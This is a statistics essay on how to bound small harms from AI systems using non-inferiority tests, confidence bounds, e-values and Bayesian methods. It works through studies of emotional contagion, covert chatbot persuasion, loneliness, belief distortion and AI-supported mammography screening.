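Technology companies have run experiments large enough to detect very small effects. The best known is a Facebook study by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, they changed the News Feeds of 689,003 people to see whether friends' emotions affected what people wrote.

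In one experiment, Facebook hid some posts with positive words, and in the other it hid some with negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Each experiment had a control group for which Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then used software to count positive and negative words in users' own posts.

| Posts hidden | Change in positive words (percentage points) | Change in negative words (percentage points) |
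|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 (0.02 SD) | +0.04 (reported as 0.001 SD) |
| Negative | +0.06 (0.008 SD) | −0.07 (0.02 SD) |

The researchers argued that even the smallest effect, 0.001 SD, was "not negligible" at Facebook's scale, because it would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

The 0.001 is probably a misprint for 0.01. Each group had about 155,000 people, so the standard error was about 0.0036 SD, and an effect of 0.001 SD could not have been statistically significant. But the study reports a p-value of 0.007, which fits an effect of about 0.01 SD.

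With a margin of 0.03 SD, all of these effects would count as negligible, since the upper bound for the largest is about 0.027 SD. The argument from scale leads to the opposite conclusion, but it is based on the number of words affected, which does not measure harm. A slightly gloomier post does not show that its writer felt worse, and the researchers did not estimate how many people became noticeably unhappy. To judge whether the total was acceptable, we would first have to convert the words into a harm people care about.

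The study also shows how an experiment can change its own sample. The researchers analyzed only people who posted during the week, but hiding emotional posts made people write less. People with fewer positive posts in their feeds wrote 3.3% fewer words than the control group. The researchers allowed for this by measuring the percentage of words that were emotional instead of the number, but that does not correct for any change in who posted.

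Facebook treated acceptance of its data policy as consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Inder Verma, wrote that the company may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. An AI company running a similar trial of a possible harm would face the same objection. If it asked for consent, the most vulnerable users might decline, and the trial would provide less evidence about them.

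Facebook has also tested whether messages encouraging people to vote affect real turnout, and found that they increased it in the 2010 US congressional elections. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports another significant increase in the 2012 presidential election, even though such messages usually have smaller effects in presidential elections.

A huge sample can still be too small if the outcome varies a lot. Lewis and Rao (2015) analyzed 25 advertising experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. The typical 95% interval for the return on the advertising was more than 100 percentage points wide. The SD of individual spending was often ten times the average, so a 5% increase in sales would be 0.005 SD. By the formula above, ruling out that effect takes about 628,000 people per arm. Lewis and Rao found that an informative experiment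 could easily require more than ten million person-weeks of data.

### How companies test product changes

Technology companies already use non-inferiority tests when they change their products. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule at the music service Spotify. A change that aims to increase music listening, for example, might have podcast listening as a "guardrail" metric, which must not fall by more than a set margin. Spotify releases a change only if:

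1. At least one of the metrics it is meant to improve gets significantly better.
2. Every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test.
3. No metric gets significantly worse.
4. The experiment passes checks on its quality.

As in equivalence testing, requiring a change to pass several tests does not raise the risk of approving a harmful one, but it makes a harmless change more likely to fail. If each test has 80% power and the metrics are independent, a harmless change passes all ten of ten guardrails only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). To restore 80% power for the overall decision, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the allowed 20% risk of rejecting a harmless change among the tests. With ten guardrails, each test then needs about 98% power, which requires roughly twice as many people as 80% power.

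The third condition can block a change whose harm is real but smaller than the margin. This is useful when the possible harm is to users' mental health, because the company would have to investigate it rather than dismiss it as negligible. In a very large experiment, though, the condition could block a change over a trivial difference.

One of the quality checks compares the number of people in each arm with the number the company intended. If a million users should split evenly but the arms have 497,000 and 503,000, the difference is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. Something in the experiment has probably removed people from one arm. The company can't learn from this check what the missing people would have reported.

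An AI company could use the same system with measures such as loneliness or signs of dependence as guardrails. It would need surveys as well as usage data, because time spent chatting could rise whether people are benefiting or becoming dependent. It would also have to justify each margin, since Spotify's rule only specifies what to do once the margins are set.

### When the required margin is out of reach

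If no feasible study can rule out a harm as large as the margin, researchers should conclude that they do not know whether the harm is negligible. They should not widen the margin to make a study feasible, a practice the European Medicines Agency also rejects. They can still report the smallest harm they could rule out.

A company could make the test feasible by limiting the release. If the system had a million interactions a day instead of a billion, a limit of 100 extra crises a year would give a margin of 2.7 in ten million. With a baseline of one crisis per million interactions, a two-arm trial would take about 14 months instead of more than 1,100 years. A passing result would support continuing at that scale but not expanding a thousandfold, because the same added risk per interaction could then cause up to 100,000 extra crises a year.

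Studying the people most at risk also helps. If all the crises occur in the 1% of interactions that involve people in distress, a trial of those people alone needs one hundredth as many interactions. For the billion-a-day system, the trial would still need about two trillion interactions per arm.

A company could instead measure something that happens before the harm, such as a response that encourages self-harm. These responses are more common than the crises they cause, and they cannot occur without the chatbot, so there is no baseline to subtract. If at most one such response in 100 led to a crisis, the margin for the responses would be 2.7 in 100 million, and by the rule of three, the company would need about 110 million interactions. It would also need evidence for the one-in-100 figure. But the test would still miss crises that followed responses nobody recognized as dangerous.

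If none of these methods is good enough, whoever set the tolerable total has to decide whether to allow the system without proof that it meets the limit. The decision could depend on how serious the possible harm is, what benefits the company has demonstrated and how quickly it could withdraw the system if problems appeared.

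## Reporting a bound instead of a verdict

Koobs and Koning argue that researchers should usually report the smallest harm they ruled out instead of a pass or a fail, even when a study is large enough to test the required margin. They think this number is more useful to whoever has to act on the study.

### The case against a single margin

With a single margin, a harm just below it counts as negligible and one just above it counts as important. If the margin is 0.03 SD, a drop in mood of 0.029 SD is acceptable and a drop of 0.031 SD is not, although nobody could explain what changes between the two. Asking an expert to pick the margin doesn't solve this. In the magazine ERCIM News, Koobs and Koning write that if a harm has no natural cutoff, "no expert or convention can make one appear".

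A verdict also loses information. At a margin of 0.03 SD, a trial with an upper bound of 0.029 SD and a trial with an upper bound of 0.003 SD both pass, although the second is far more reassuring. A verdict can go out of date too, because the margin for one interaction shrinks as a chatbot's use grows, while the trial's upper bound stays the same.

Koobs and Koning therefore propose a different procedure:

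1. Choose the acceptable error rate, α, before collecting data.
2. Work out which margins the study would pass, out of all possible margins.
3. Report the smallest one.

For a harm, this number is the upper end of the confidence interval. With an α of 2.5%, it is the usual upper bound, d + 1.96 × SE, which was 0.026 SD in the earlier chatbot example. The true harm will equal or exceed the reported number in at most 2.5% of studies.

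Westlake effectively proposed reporting a bound in 1976, and in 1986 Hauck and Anderson suggested plotting it for a range of error rates. The statisticians who took up the idea after Westlake saw the bound as an informal description of the data, whereas Koobs and Koning want it to replace the test.

### From the effect to the total harm

Their main argument is that a decision-maker can calculate the loss from any decision as if the true effect were equal to the upper bound. They assume only that a larger effect never makes the consequences of a decision better. The real loss can then exceed the calculated loss only if the true effect exceeds the bound, which happens in at most 2.5% of studies. This guarantee covers every available decision at once, including one that somebody thinks of after seeing the results.

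Koobs and Koning give the example of a regulator who must recommend a daily intake of a food that contains an unknown concentration of a harmful substance. A bound on the concentration gives a bound on the damage for each daily intake the regulator could recommend, while a pass or fail result at one concentration does not.

Deciding how widely to release a chatbot is a similar problem. The loss is the number of interactions, N, times the added risk, times the severity, h. If U is the upper bound on the added risk per interaction, then

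total harm ≤ N × U × h

with the same confidence as U itself. Suppose expert reviewers examine a billion interactions and find no crisis that the chatbot caused. The upper bound is about 3.7 in a billion. At a billion interactions a day, the chatbot would cause at most about 1,350 crises a year, and if each costs ten years of healthy life, at most 13,500 years. With a limit of 100 crises a year, a test would simply fail. But the regulator can also use the bound to work out that about 74 million interactions a day would keep the total within the limit, and could allow a release of that size.

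If the loss is not proportional to the effect, the decision-maker can put the bound into whatever formula relates them. For example, an upper bound of 0.026 SD on a drop in mood means that at most about 70,000 of 100 million users would cross a threshold that 1% of people are already past, if moods are normally distributed and everyone shifts by the same amount. The 2.5% error rate does not cover mistakes in these assumptions, in N or in h, or a change in the users. If the next billion conversations involve more people in distress, U may be too low.

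### What an e-value is

The guarantee requires α to be fixed in advance, but a reader may want a different error rate from the one the researchers chose. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, illustrates the problem with choosing α after seeing the data. In the example, researchers report significance at the 1% level whenever the p-value is 0.01 or less, and otherwise test at 5%. They use the 1% level only when the result has already met it, so if there is no effect, every test they report at that level is a false positive.

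E-values are a newer measure of evidence that makes a choice like this possible. They are easiest to understand through betting. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a bettor who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets against the null hypothesis as patients join a trial. The e-value is the bettor's current wealth. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets must be fair or unfavorable, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. More formally, *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) defines an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

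Suppose the null hypothesis is that at least 10% of conversations leave the user in a worse mood. Someone who doubts this bets on a series of conversations, each with a different user. The bettor's wealth grows by 5% after a harmless conversation and falls by 45% after a harmful one. If exactly 10% are harmful, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the bet is fair. If more than 10% are harmful, the bettor loses money on average. After 100 conversations, two of them harmful, the $1 has become

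1.05⁹⁸ × 0.55² ≈ $36

With ten harmful conversations it would have shrunk to about 20 cents.

A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, because turning $1 into a lot of money is unlikely in a fair game. The chance of reaching $20 or more is at most one in 20, since otherwise the average would be above $1. *E-values* (2019) gives the general rule that an e-value exceeds c with probability at most 1/c when the null hypothesis is true. An e-value of 20 is therefore enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, and 100 is enough at the 1% level.

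The bettor may also stop at any time, as long as the decision uses only the results so far. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) cautions that this requires e-values designed for it, such as running bets, because a method valid at each fixed time can fail if researchers stop at the most favorable moment. With a suitable e-value, a company could check its evidence every day after a release without raising the error rate.

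E-values are also easy to combine. Researchers can multiply e-values from independent studies of the same question, so two trials that each give an e-value of 10 together give 100. If two analyses use the same data, researchers can average the e-values instead.

### Picking the margin after seeing the data

Koobs and Koning calculate an e-value for every margin, each against the null hypothesis that the harm is at least that large. Plotting the results gives what they call an equivalence curve. For a difference between averages, one simple e-value compares how probable the observed difference d would be if there were no harm with how probable it would be if the harm were δ. The ratio of the two is

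e = exp[(δ² − 2dδ) / (2 × SE²)]

In the chatbot trial, where d is 0.01 SD and the standard error is 0.008, the e-value is 1 for a margin of 0.02 SD, about 10 for 0.03 and over 500 for 0.04. The bound for an error rate of α is the smallest margin above the estimate with an e-value of at least 1/α.

| Stated error rate | Ordinary bound, error rate fixed in advance (SD) | E-value needed | Bound from this equivalence curve (SD) |
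|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.020 | 10 | 0.030 |
| 5% | 0.023 | 20 | 0.032 |
| 2.5% | 0.026 | 40 | 0.034 |
| 1% | 0.029 | 100 | 0.036 |

A reader can use only one row of the ordinary bounds and has to choose it in advance, but can use any point on the equivalence curve, even after seeing the results. For example, someone who decides after the trial to claim that the harm is below 0.03 SD can report a stated error rate of about 10%. However, the equivalence curve gives wider bounds. A trial that observed a difference of exactly zero would need nearly twice as many people for the curve to match the ordinary bound at 2.5%.

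The remaining guarantee limits the average penalty for false claims. Suppose a false claim incurs a penalty of one divided by its stated error rate, and a true claim incurs none. The penalty is then 20 for a false claim at 5% and 100 for one at 1%. Over many repetitions of the study, the average penalty is at most 1, however the researchers choose the margin. This is because they can make a false claim only if the e-value against the true harm is at least as large as the penalty, and that e-value averages at most 1.

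Koning's researchers break this rule. If there is no effect, they make a false claim at the 1% level in 1% of studies and at the 5% level in another 4%. The penalties for these claims are 100 and 20, so the average penalty is 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20, or 1.8.

Under this guarantee, all of the claims with a stated error rate of 1% could be false, if researchers make such claims rarely enough. But a researcher who never states an error rate above 5% will make a false claim in at most 5% of studies, because each false claim counts for at least 20 (1 divided by its stated error rate). *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) shows that good tests of this kind must be based on e-values, so ordinary p-values cannot offer the same freedom.

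### Objections from statisticians and regulators

Ng objected in 2003 that a repeat trial would pass a margin taken from the first trial's data only about half the time. This margin equals the first trial's upper bound, so the second trial's bound is about as likely to land above it as below. Ng accepted that claiming the smallest margin that passes does not raise the error rate, but considered the method exploratory and unacceptable for confirming a result.

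Campbell and Gustafson, who objected that such a margin always passes, recommend reporting the confidence interval when nobody set a margin beforehand. But they think this is less formal than an equivalence test.

Koobs and Koning reply that both objections assume the bound has to serve as the margin of a test, and they do not want to use it that way. Two trials will usually produce different bounds, but each method of calculating a bound still has its stated error rate. They think people should compare statistical methods by the guarantees those methods give decision-makers, and that by this measure the bound is at least as rigorous as the test.

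European regulators have partly accepted this reasoning. Campbell and Gustafson quote the regulators' 2001 advice on a trial comparing two versions of a drug, with prespecified limits of 0.80 and 1.25 for the ratio. The regulators would accept a narrower interval, such as 0.90 to 1.15, as the finding, but would not let the company widen the limits to fit an interval of 0.75 to 1.20. Reporting an upper bound works the same way in both cases, because it means reporting what the trial excluded without changing the limits.

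The European Medicines Agency (EMA) still wants a prespecified margin, though. Its *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, which would replace the 2001 advice, keeps the fixed-margin test. The draft closed for comments in May 2026 and is not yet final. Koobs and Koning want regulators to stop demanding a result at one fixed margin unless a regulatory decision depends on it.

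American regulators have sometimes given more weight to the size of the harm a trial could exclude than to whether the trial passed its own test. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials of ximelagatran, a drug to prevent strokes, that passed with a prespecified margin of two percentage points. Advisers to the FDA later called the margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly because the drug might damage the liver. For Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, the company had not specified a non-inferiority margin. An FDA reviewer applied the standard margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points on a blood-sugar measure, and accepted the drug as non-inferior because the upper bound was 0.3.

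Prespecifying a margin still has a non-statistical advantage, because it commits people before they know which answer would suit them. After seeing an upper bound of 1,350 crises a year, a company that wants to release its chatbot may decide that 1,500 would have been tolerable. The bound is still correct, but reporting it doesn't prevent the company from raising its limit on total harm.

### Bounds in two AI papers

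*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether language models can tell when someone has interfered with their internal computation. Ferrara altered a model's internal activity in some runs but not others, and asked the model whether anything had changed. The score is the probability that the model's report points more strongly to a change in an altered run than in an unaltered one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 50%.

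Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the score was about 50.07%. Ferrara reported the smallest advantage over guessing that the data exclude, instead of choosing a margin. It was 0.11 percentage points at the 5% level, 0.125 at the 1% level and 0.15 at the 0.01% level. An advantage of 0.10 points remained possible. These are ordinary bounds, so the e-value guarantee does not apply when a reader picks one of the three after seeing them.

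The experiment had good assay sensitivity, since a model that Ferrara had trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs. But the 11,216 pairs came from only two of the eight models in the study. The result also depends heavily on how to treat pairs with unreadable answers, which Ferrara dropped. Counting those answers as reports of no change would have moved another measure of the models' ability by 32 times its original estimate and reversed its sign. A bound that allows only for chance can therefore be much too narrow, however many runs it is based on.

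*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* examines why a new version of an AI model scores research proposals differently from the old one. To test whether differences in knowledge explain the gap, the researchers gave both versions the same facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.060 SD, and the data excluded an effect of 0.143 SD or more. The original gaps were around 0.3 SD, so supplying these facts closes less than about half of the difference. Readers can work this out from the bound without a definition of a negligible change in scores.

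In another experiment, an AI model revised proposals over six rounds using one judge's feedback. According to the paper, the results rule out judge-specific gains of 0.262 SD or more, but gains of 0.10 to 0.25 SD remain possible.

The paper warns against calling any of these results equivalence, because nobody had decided how large an effect must be to matter. Even an effect of 0.143 SD could be too large for some purposes.

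### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian methods start with a prior, which describes how plausible each effect size is before the study. They combine it with the data to produce a posterior, which describes how plausible each size is afterward. Unlike a p-value or a confidence interval, the posterior gives the probability that the harm is below a certain size. In the chatbot trial, with a prior that favors no size over any other, the probability is about 89% that the harm is below 0.02 SD and 99% that it is below 0.03 SD.

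In one common method, researchers compare the posterior with a region of practical equivalence, the range of effects they consider negligible. They find the narrowest interval that contains, say, 95% of the posterior probability. If the interval lies entirely inside the region, they conclude that the effect is negligible, and if it lies entirely outside, they conclude that the effect matters. Otherwise they withhold judgment. This is much like three-sided testing, and it also needs a margin, because the edges of the region are −δ and +δ.

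In their paper on *baymedr*, a software package for clinical trials, Linde and van Ravenzwaaij (2023) prefer Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Readers can multiply it by the odds they gave the hypotheses before the study to get their odds afterward, so readers who disagreed at the start can all use the same figure. A Bayes factor can also provide evidence that an effect is negligible, which a non-significant p-value cannot.

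An interval Bayes factor compares effects inside the margin with effects outside it. Researchers have to choose a prior for the size of the effect as well as the margin, and the result can depend heavily on the prior. In the chatbot trial, suppose the margin is 0.02 SD in either direction. If the prior is a bell curve around zero with a spread of 0.1 SD, the Bayes factor in favor of a negligible effect is about 46. If the spread is 0.02 SD, it is about 7. The posterior probability of a negligible effect hardly changes, at 90% and 94%. The wider prior gives a negligible effect a much lower probability at the start, so the same data shift the odds much further.

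Researchers can avoid setting a margin by testing whether the effect is exactly zero. Linde and van Ravenzwaaij count this as an advantage over the two one-sided tests, which require a margin. But Tukey's objection applies, since two different systems will hardly ever have exactly the same effect. When researchers do use a margin, Linde and van Ravenzwaaij say experts should set it independently of the data.

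For harm from AI systems, the posterior may be more useful than either method. Multiplying each possible effect by N × h gives a probability distribution for the total harm, which might show, for example, a 3% chance of more than 1,000 crises a year. This requires choosing a prior but not a margin. A company and its critics would probably choose different priors, so a study should report results for several.

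### Decisions that still need a threshold

Koobs and Koning accept that a fixed test is enough when the loss depends only on whether the effect is above or below one value. They think such cases are rare because, if they were common, researchers would find margins easier to choose. But margins may also be hard to choose because people disagree about how much harm is acceptable, or because nobody with authority has set a limit. A legal limit of 100 crises a year creates a cutoff even if the 101st crisis is no worse than the 100th.

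Whether to release a model at a planned scale is a yes-or-no decision, so someone has to say which upper bounds would be low enough. Automated decision rules, such as Spotify's for approving product changes, also need a cutoff because no person weighs each result. Regulators who want to apply the same standard to every company need one too. Researchers planning a trial need at least a target for the upper bound to work out how many people to recruit.

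A bound is more useful than a verdict for decisions with many possible answers, such as how far to expand a limited release, how much to spend on safeguards and which harm to study next.

Even for a release decision, the threshold can apply to the total harm instead of the effect of one interaction. Whoever is responsible would set the tolerable total before the trial, and the researchers would report the upper bound. The release could go ahead if N × U × h is below that total. If the number of users later doubles, the company can repeat the calculation with the same bound, as long as the new users and their conversations resemble those in the trial.

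## What studies of AI systems have been able to rule out

If a study reports an estimate and a confidence interval, readers can work out which effect sizes it rules out, even if it never had a margin. Here we do this for studies of political persuasion, loneliness, distorted beliefs and missed cancers. Only the cancer trial had a margin set in advance.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The title of the persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues describes its result as "little effect". Of the 3,160 participants, 1,422 had the covert chatbot and 1,738 had the unmodified one. The three final questions about universal basic income were answered by 2,566 participants. The estimated shift toward the chatbot's side was 0.034 SD, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.069.

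The upper bound is 0.069 SD, so the effect counts as negligible if the margin is 0.1 SD. The study does not show that the effect is negligible with a margin of 0.05 SD, even using a 90% interval, which ends at about 0.064. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, a study would need about 25,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 0.05 SD.

Velez and colleagues call the effect small because it is similar to the effect of campaign advertisements on how much voters like a candidate. They also compare it with nine trials in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD. These comparisons show that covert persuasion was weak relative to other persuasion, but they don't show that an effect of this size is harmless, since campaigns still pay for advertisements with similar effects.

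One openly persuasive conversation moved the same three-question index by 0.36 SD, so the small covert effect is not due to questions that are insensitive to changes of opinion.

The result is less reassuring when expressed in votes. Velez and colleagues treated one question as a vote and estimated a shift of 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. If half the voters in a referendum used a chatbot that pushed them all toward "no", a 3.7-point shift among them would lower the total "yes" vote by about 1.85 points, enough to turn a 51.5% win into a loss. A 1-point shift would reverse a 50.4% win. Velez and colleagues concede that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

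A margin of 1 percentage point would be more suitable for a vote that close. If covert persuasion had no effect, a study like this one would need about 37,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 1 point or more. Most academics could not recruit that many people, but a large AI company easily could.

The experiment also differs from a real attempt to sway a vote. The chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, whereas a company with a political goal would push everyone the same way. In an unplanned analysis by Velez and colleagues, opponents of a basic income moved by 0.057 SD and supporters by 0.022 SD, so the overall figure of 0.034 depends partly on how many of each took part. The experiment did not measure the effect of a chatbot reinforcing a view that someone already holds.

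### Why exposure matters

Only 60% of the covert group had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned a basic income. The estimate of 0.034 SD is an average over the whole group, including the other 40%, so it measures the effect of being given the covert chatbot rather than the effect of a persuasive conversation.

Velez and colleagues estimated the second effect by dividing the first by the difference in exposure. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. The result is 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. This assumes that the covert instructions changed people's opinions only through such conversations.

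The study rules out an effect of 0.1 SD or larger from having the covert chatbot for eight weeks, but not from actually hearing its arguments.

The upper bound for a single interaction depends on which conversations are counted. People in the covert group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 each. If the effects add up evenly and do not fade, the upper bound of 0.069 SD is equivalent to about 0.001 SD per conversation. But the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, or roughly 2.2 per person. Dividing by those conversations alone gives about 0.03 SD per conversation, about 30 times as much.

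Multiplying either figure by the matching number of conversations gives the same total. The smaller one is misleading if exposure changes, and exposure changed easily in the experiment. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues then added an economics news story and some suggested conversation topics to the platform for everyone, and within three weeks the share rose to 60%. At the earlier pace, this would have taken 11 more weeks. A company could raise exposure in the same way by redesigning its home page, without making the chatbot any more persuasive.

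Exposure could also be lower in ordinary use, since the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject that comes up easily. A company that tried harder to persuade users might lose them. Even with this restrained chatbot, people in the covert group were 0.13 SD more inclined to say it was trying to persuade them and were less willing to keep using it.

The effect may also depend on timing. It was an estimated 0.099 SD among the 24% of respondents whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous week. This would make sense if the effect fades within days, in which case a company could achieve more by waiting until just before a vote. However, Velez and colleagues caution against treating these estimates as causal, because they defined the groups by what people did during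 the experiment. They canceled another survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts, which must be known to set a margin for repeated conversations.

### Loneliness in a trial where everyone used a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked), which made nine groups. People reported their loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. At the start, the average was 2.22 and the SD was 0.77.

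The first version of the paper reported several significant differences, including that people who discussed personal topics ended up 0.032 points lonelier than people who chose their own topics. A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

Repeated measurements probably explain much of the change. The original calculation had 4,896 degrees of freedom, although only 981 people took part. It seems to have treated five surveys from one person as if five different people had answered them. Another analysis in the same paper allowed for the repetition, and its results imply a correlation of about 0.5 between one person's answers, after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. By the formula for the design effect,

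1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

so the standard error should be √3 times as large, or about 0.024 points instead of 0.014. A difference of 0.032 points is then not significant.

We can use the analysis that allowed for repetition to calculate what the trial excludes. In the table, a positive number means more loneliness.

| Comparison | Estimate (points) | Upper bound (points) | Upper bound (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
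| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Personal instead of free choice of topics | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Non-personal instead of free choice of topics | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

These bounds are approximate because the paper rounds its estimates and standard errors to two decimal places. Without that rounding, the last bound could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.11 SD. The trial therefore comes close to ruling out an increase in loneliness of 0.1 SD from any of these choices, but it does not rule out an increase of 0.05 SD from the choice of topic. It also does not rule out that text makes people up to about 0.08 SD lonelier than either voice does.

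The bounds are fairly tight for a trial of this size. With about 327 people using each type of chatbot, a simple comparison of final scores would have had an upper bound of about 0.15 SD even if the groups' average scores had been identical. Measuring loneliness at the start made the bounds much tighter, because the starting scores and the other factors in the analysis explain about three quarters of the variation in later scores.

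The trial rules out less for emotional dependence, which the researchers measured on a scale from 1 to 5. People who used text scored an estimated 0.05 points higher than people who used the engaging voice, with an upper bound of about 0.11 points, or 0.15 SD. "No significant effect" is therefore compatible with a harm nearly twice as large here as in the comparison between text and voice for loneliness.

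Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so none of these numbers limits how large the effect of using one, compared with not using one, could be. Average loneliness fell slightly during the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that without a group that did not use a chatbot, they cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of holidays or the season.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Each additional SD of daily use was associated with an increase in loneliness of about 0.03 points, or 0.04 SD. This association does not give an upper bound on the harm, because people decided how much to use the chatbot. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and then turned to ChatGPT because of it. The analysis adjusts for loneliness at the start, but not for events like this.

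People in the trial also used the chatbot little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, with the heaviest user averaging less than 28 minutes. The trial could not have detected a harm that appears only after hours of daily use or after several months.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has a more suitable comparator for the effect of chatbot use itself. It assigned some people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, and others to a control activity without AI. The researchers checked every day that people were doing what they had agreed to do. They also describe an earlier study that told its control group to use AI and the internet as usual, a comparison that would measure only the effect of additional use.

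### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues did not compare groups at all. Their AI classifiers rated a conversation as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. In a summary of the research, Anthropic gives the following rates for severe cases:

- about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs
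- about 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments
- about 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions, such as letting Claude make many personal decisions

These numbers measure prevalence rather than an effect, because they don't account for what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who believes their family is spying on them might have found the same confirmation from a friend or an online forum.

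The share of conversations that leave a user with a stronger false belief doesn't show how many of those cases the chatbot caused, or whether it reduces false beliefs overall. Suppose the share is 76 in every 100,000. If 70 of these users would have found equally convincing support elsewhere, the chatbot adds only six cases. If none would have, it adds all 76. The chatbot may also talk other users out of false beliefs, as in the conspiracy-theory trials that Velez and colleagues cite. If it did so in 100 of every 100,000 conversations, there would be fewer false beliefs overall.

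Sharma and colleagues call most of what they counted "potential", because a transcript rarely shows what a person believes or does afterward. They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets. Even if these rates are minimums for how often such harm occurs, Claude's effect could be smaller, because some of these people would have sent an equally regrettable message without help.

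Sharma and colleagues consider a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At the measured rates, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. They conclude that low rates can still mean large absolute numbers. Anthropic likewise describes the severe cases as very rare but says they affect a substantial number of people.

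The multiplication is right, and it shows that "fewer than one in a thousand" can still mean many conversations. But the result is the number of risky conversations, not the number of people harmed. One person may have many of these conversations, and most of the conversations may do no lasting damage. To compare the total with a limit on harm, we would also need to know how often a risky conversation leads to a serious event. At 76,000 a day, there would be about 28 million risky conversations a year. For the chatbot to cause no more than 100 serious events a year through these conversations, at most one conversation in 280,000 could lead to a serious event. The study has no data on that fraction, and classifier errors make the 76,000 uncertain too.

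The rate may also differ for other chatbots. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude.

The closest the paper comes to a comparison is a trend among conversations that users chose to rate, in which moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models might have caused the increase, but so might changes in who submits ratings or what people discuss. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, so a company that relied on ratings to detect the problem could miss it or make it worse.

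Anthropic lists randomized trials as one way to learn more. A company could randomly give some users a version of the chatbot that challenges doubtful claims more often, then survey all users in the trial about their beliefs. Like the trial by Fang and colleagues, this would measure how the effects of the two versions differ. Measuring the effect of the chatbot itself would require a comparison group that used something else.

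### Missed cancers in AI-supported screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. A trial called MASAI tested whether AI could safely replace many second readings. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk images. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

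The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defines success as a rate no more than 20% higher with AI than without it. The registration appeared on April 9, 2021, three days before the trial began, so the researchers could not have chosen the margin to suit the results.

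In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write that they set the margin by considering the "interplay" of interval cancers and the radiologists' workload. In other words, they would accept some additional missed cancers in return for fewer readings. Neither document states how many additional missed cancers would be acceptable for a given reduction in readings.

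The trial's margin allowed a 20% increase in interval cancers, and we can use the results to work out how many readings would be saved for each extra cancer. Among the first 80,000 women, AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, or about 920 per 1,000 women. The interval cancer rate in the comparison group was eventually 1.76 per 1,000, so a 20% increase would be about 0.35 per 1,000, or one more interval cancer for roughly every 2,600 readings saved. That might be a reasonable trade where radiologists are scarce, because they could use the time to diagnose other patients. But patients and doctors could debate this ratio more easily than an unexplained 20%.

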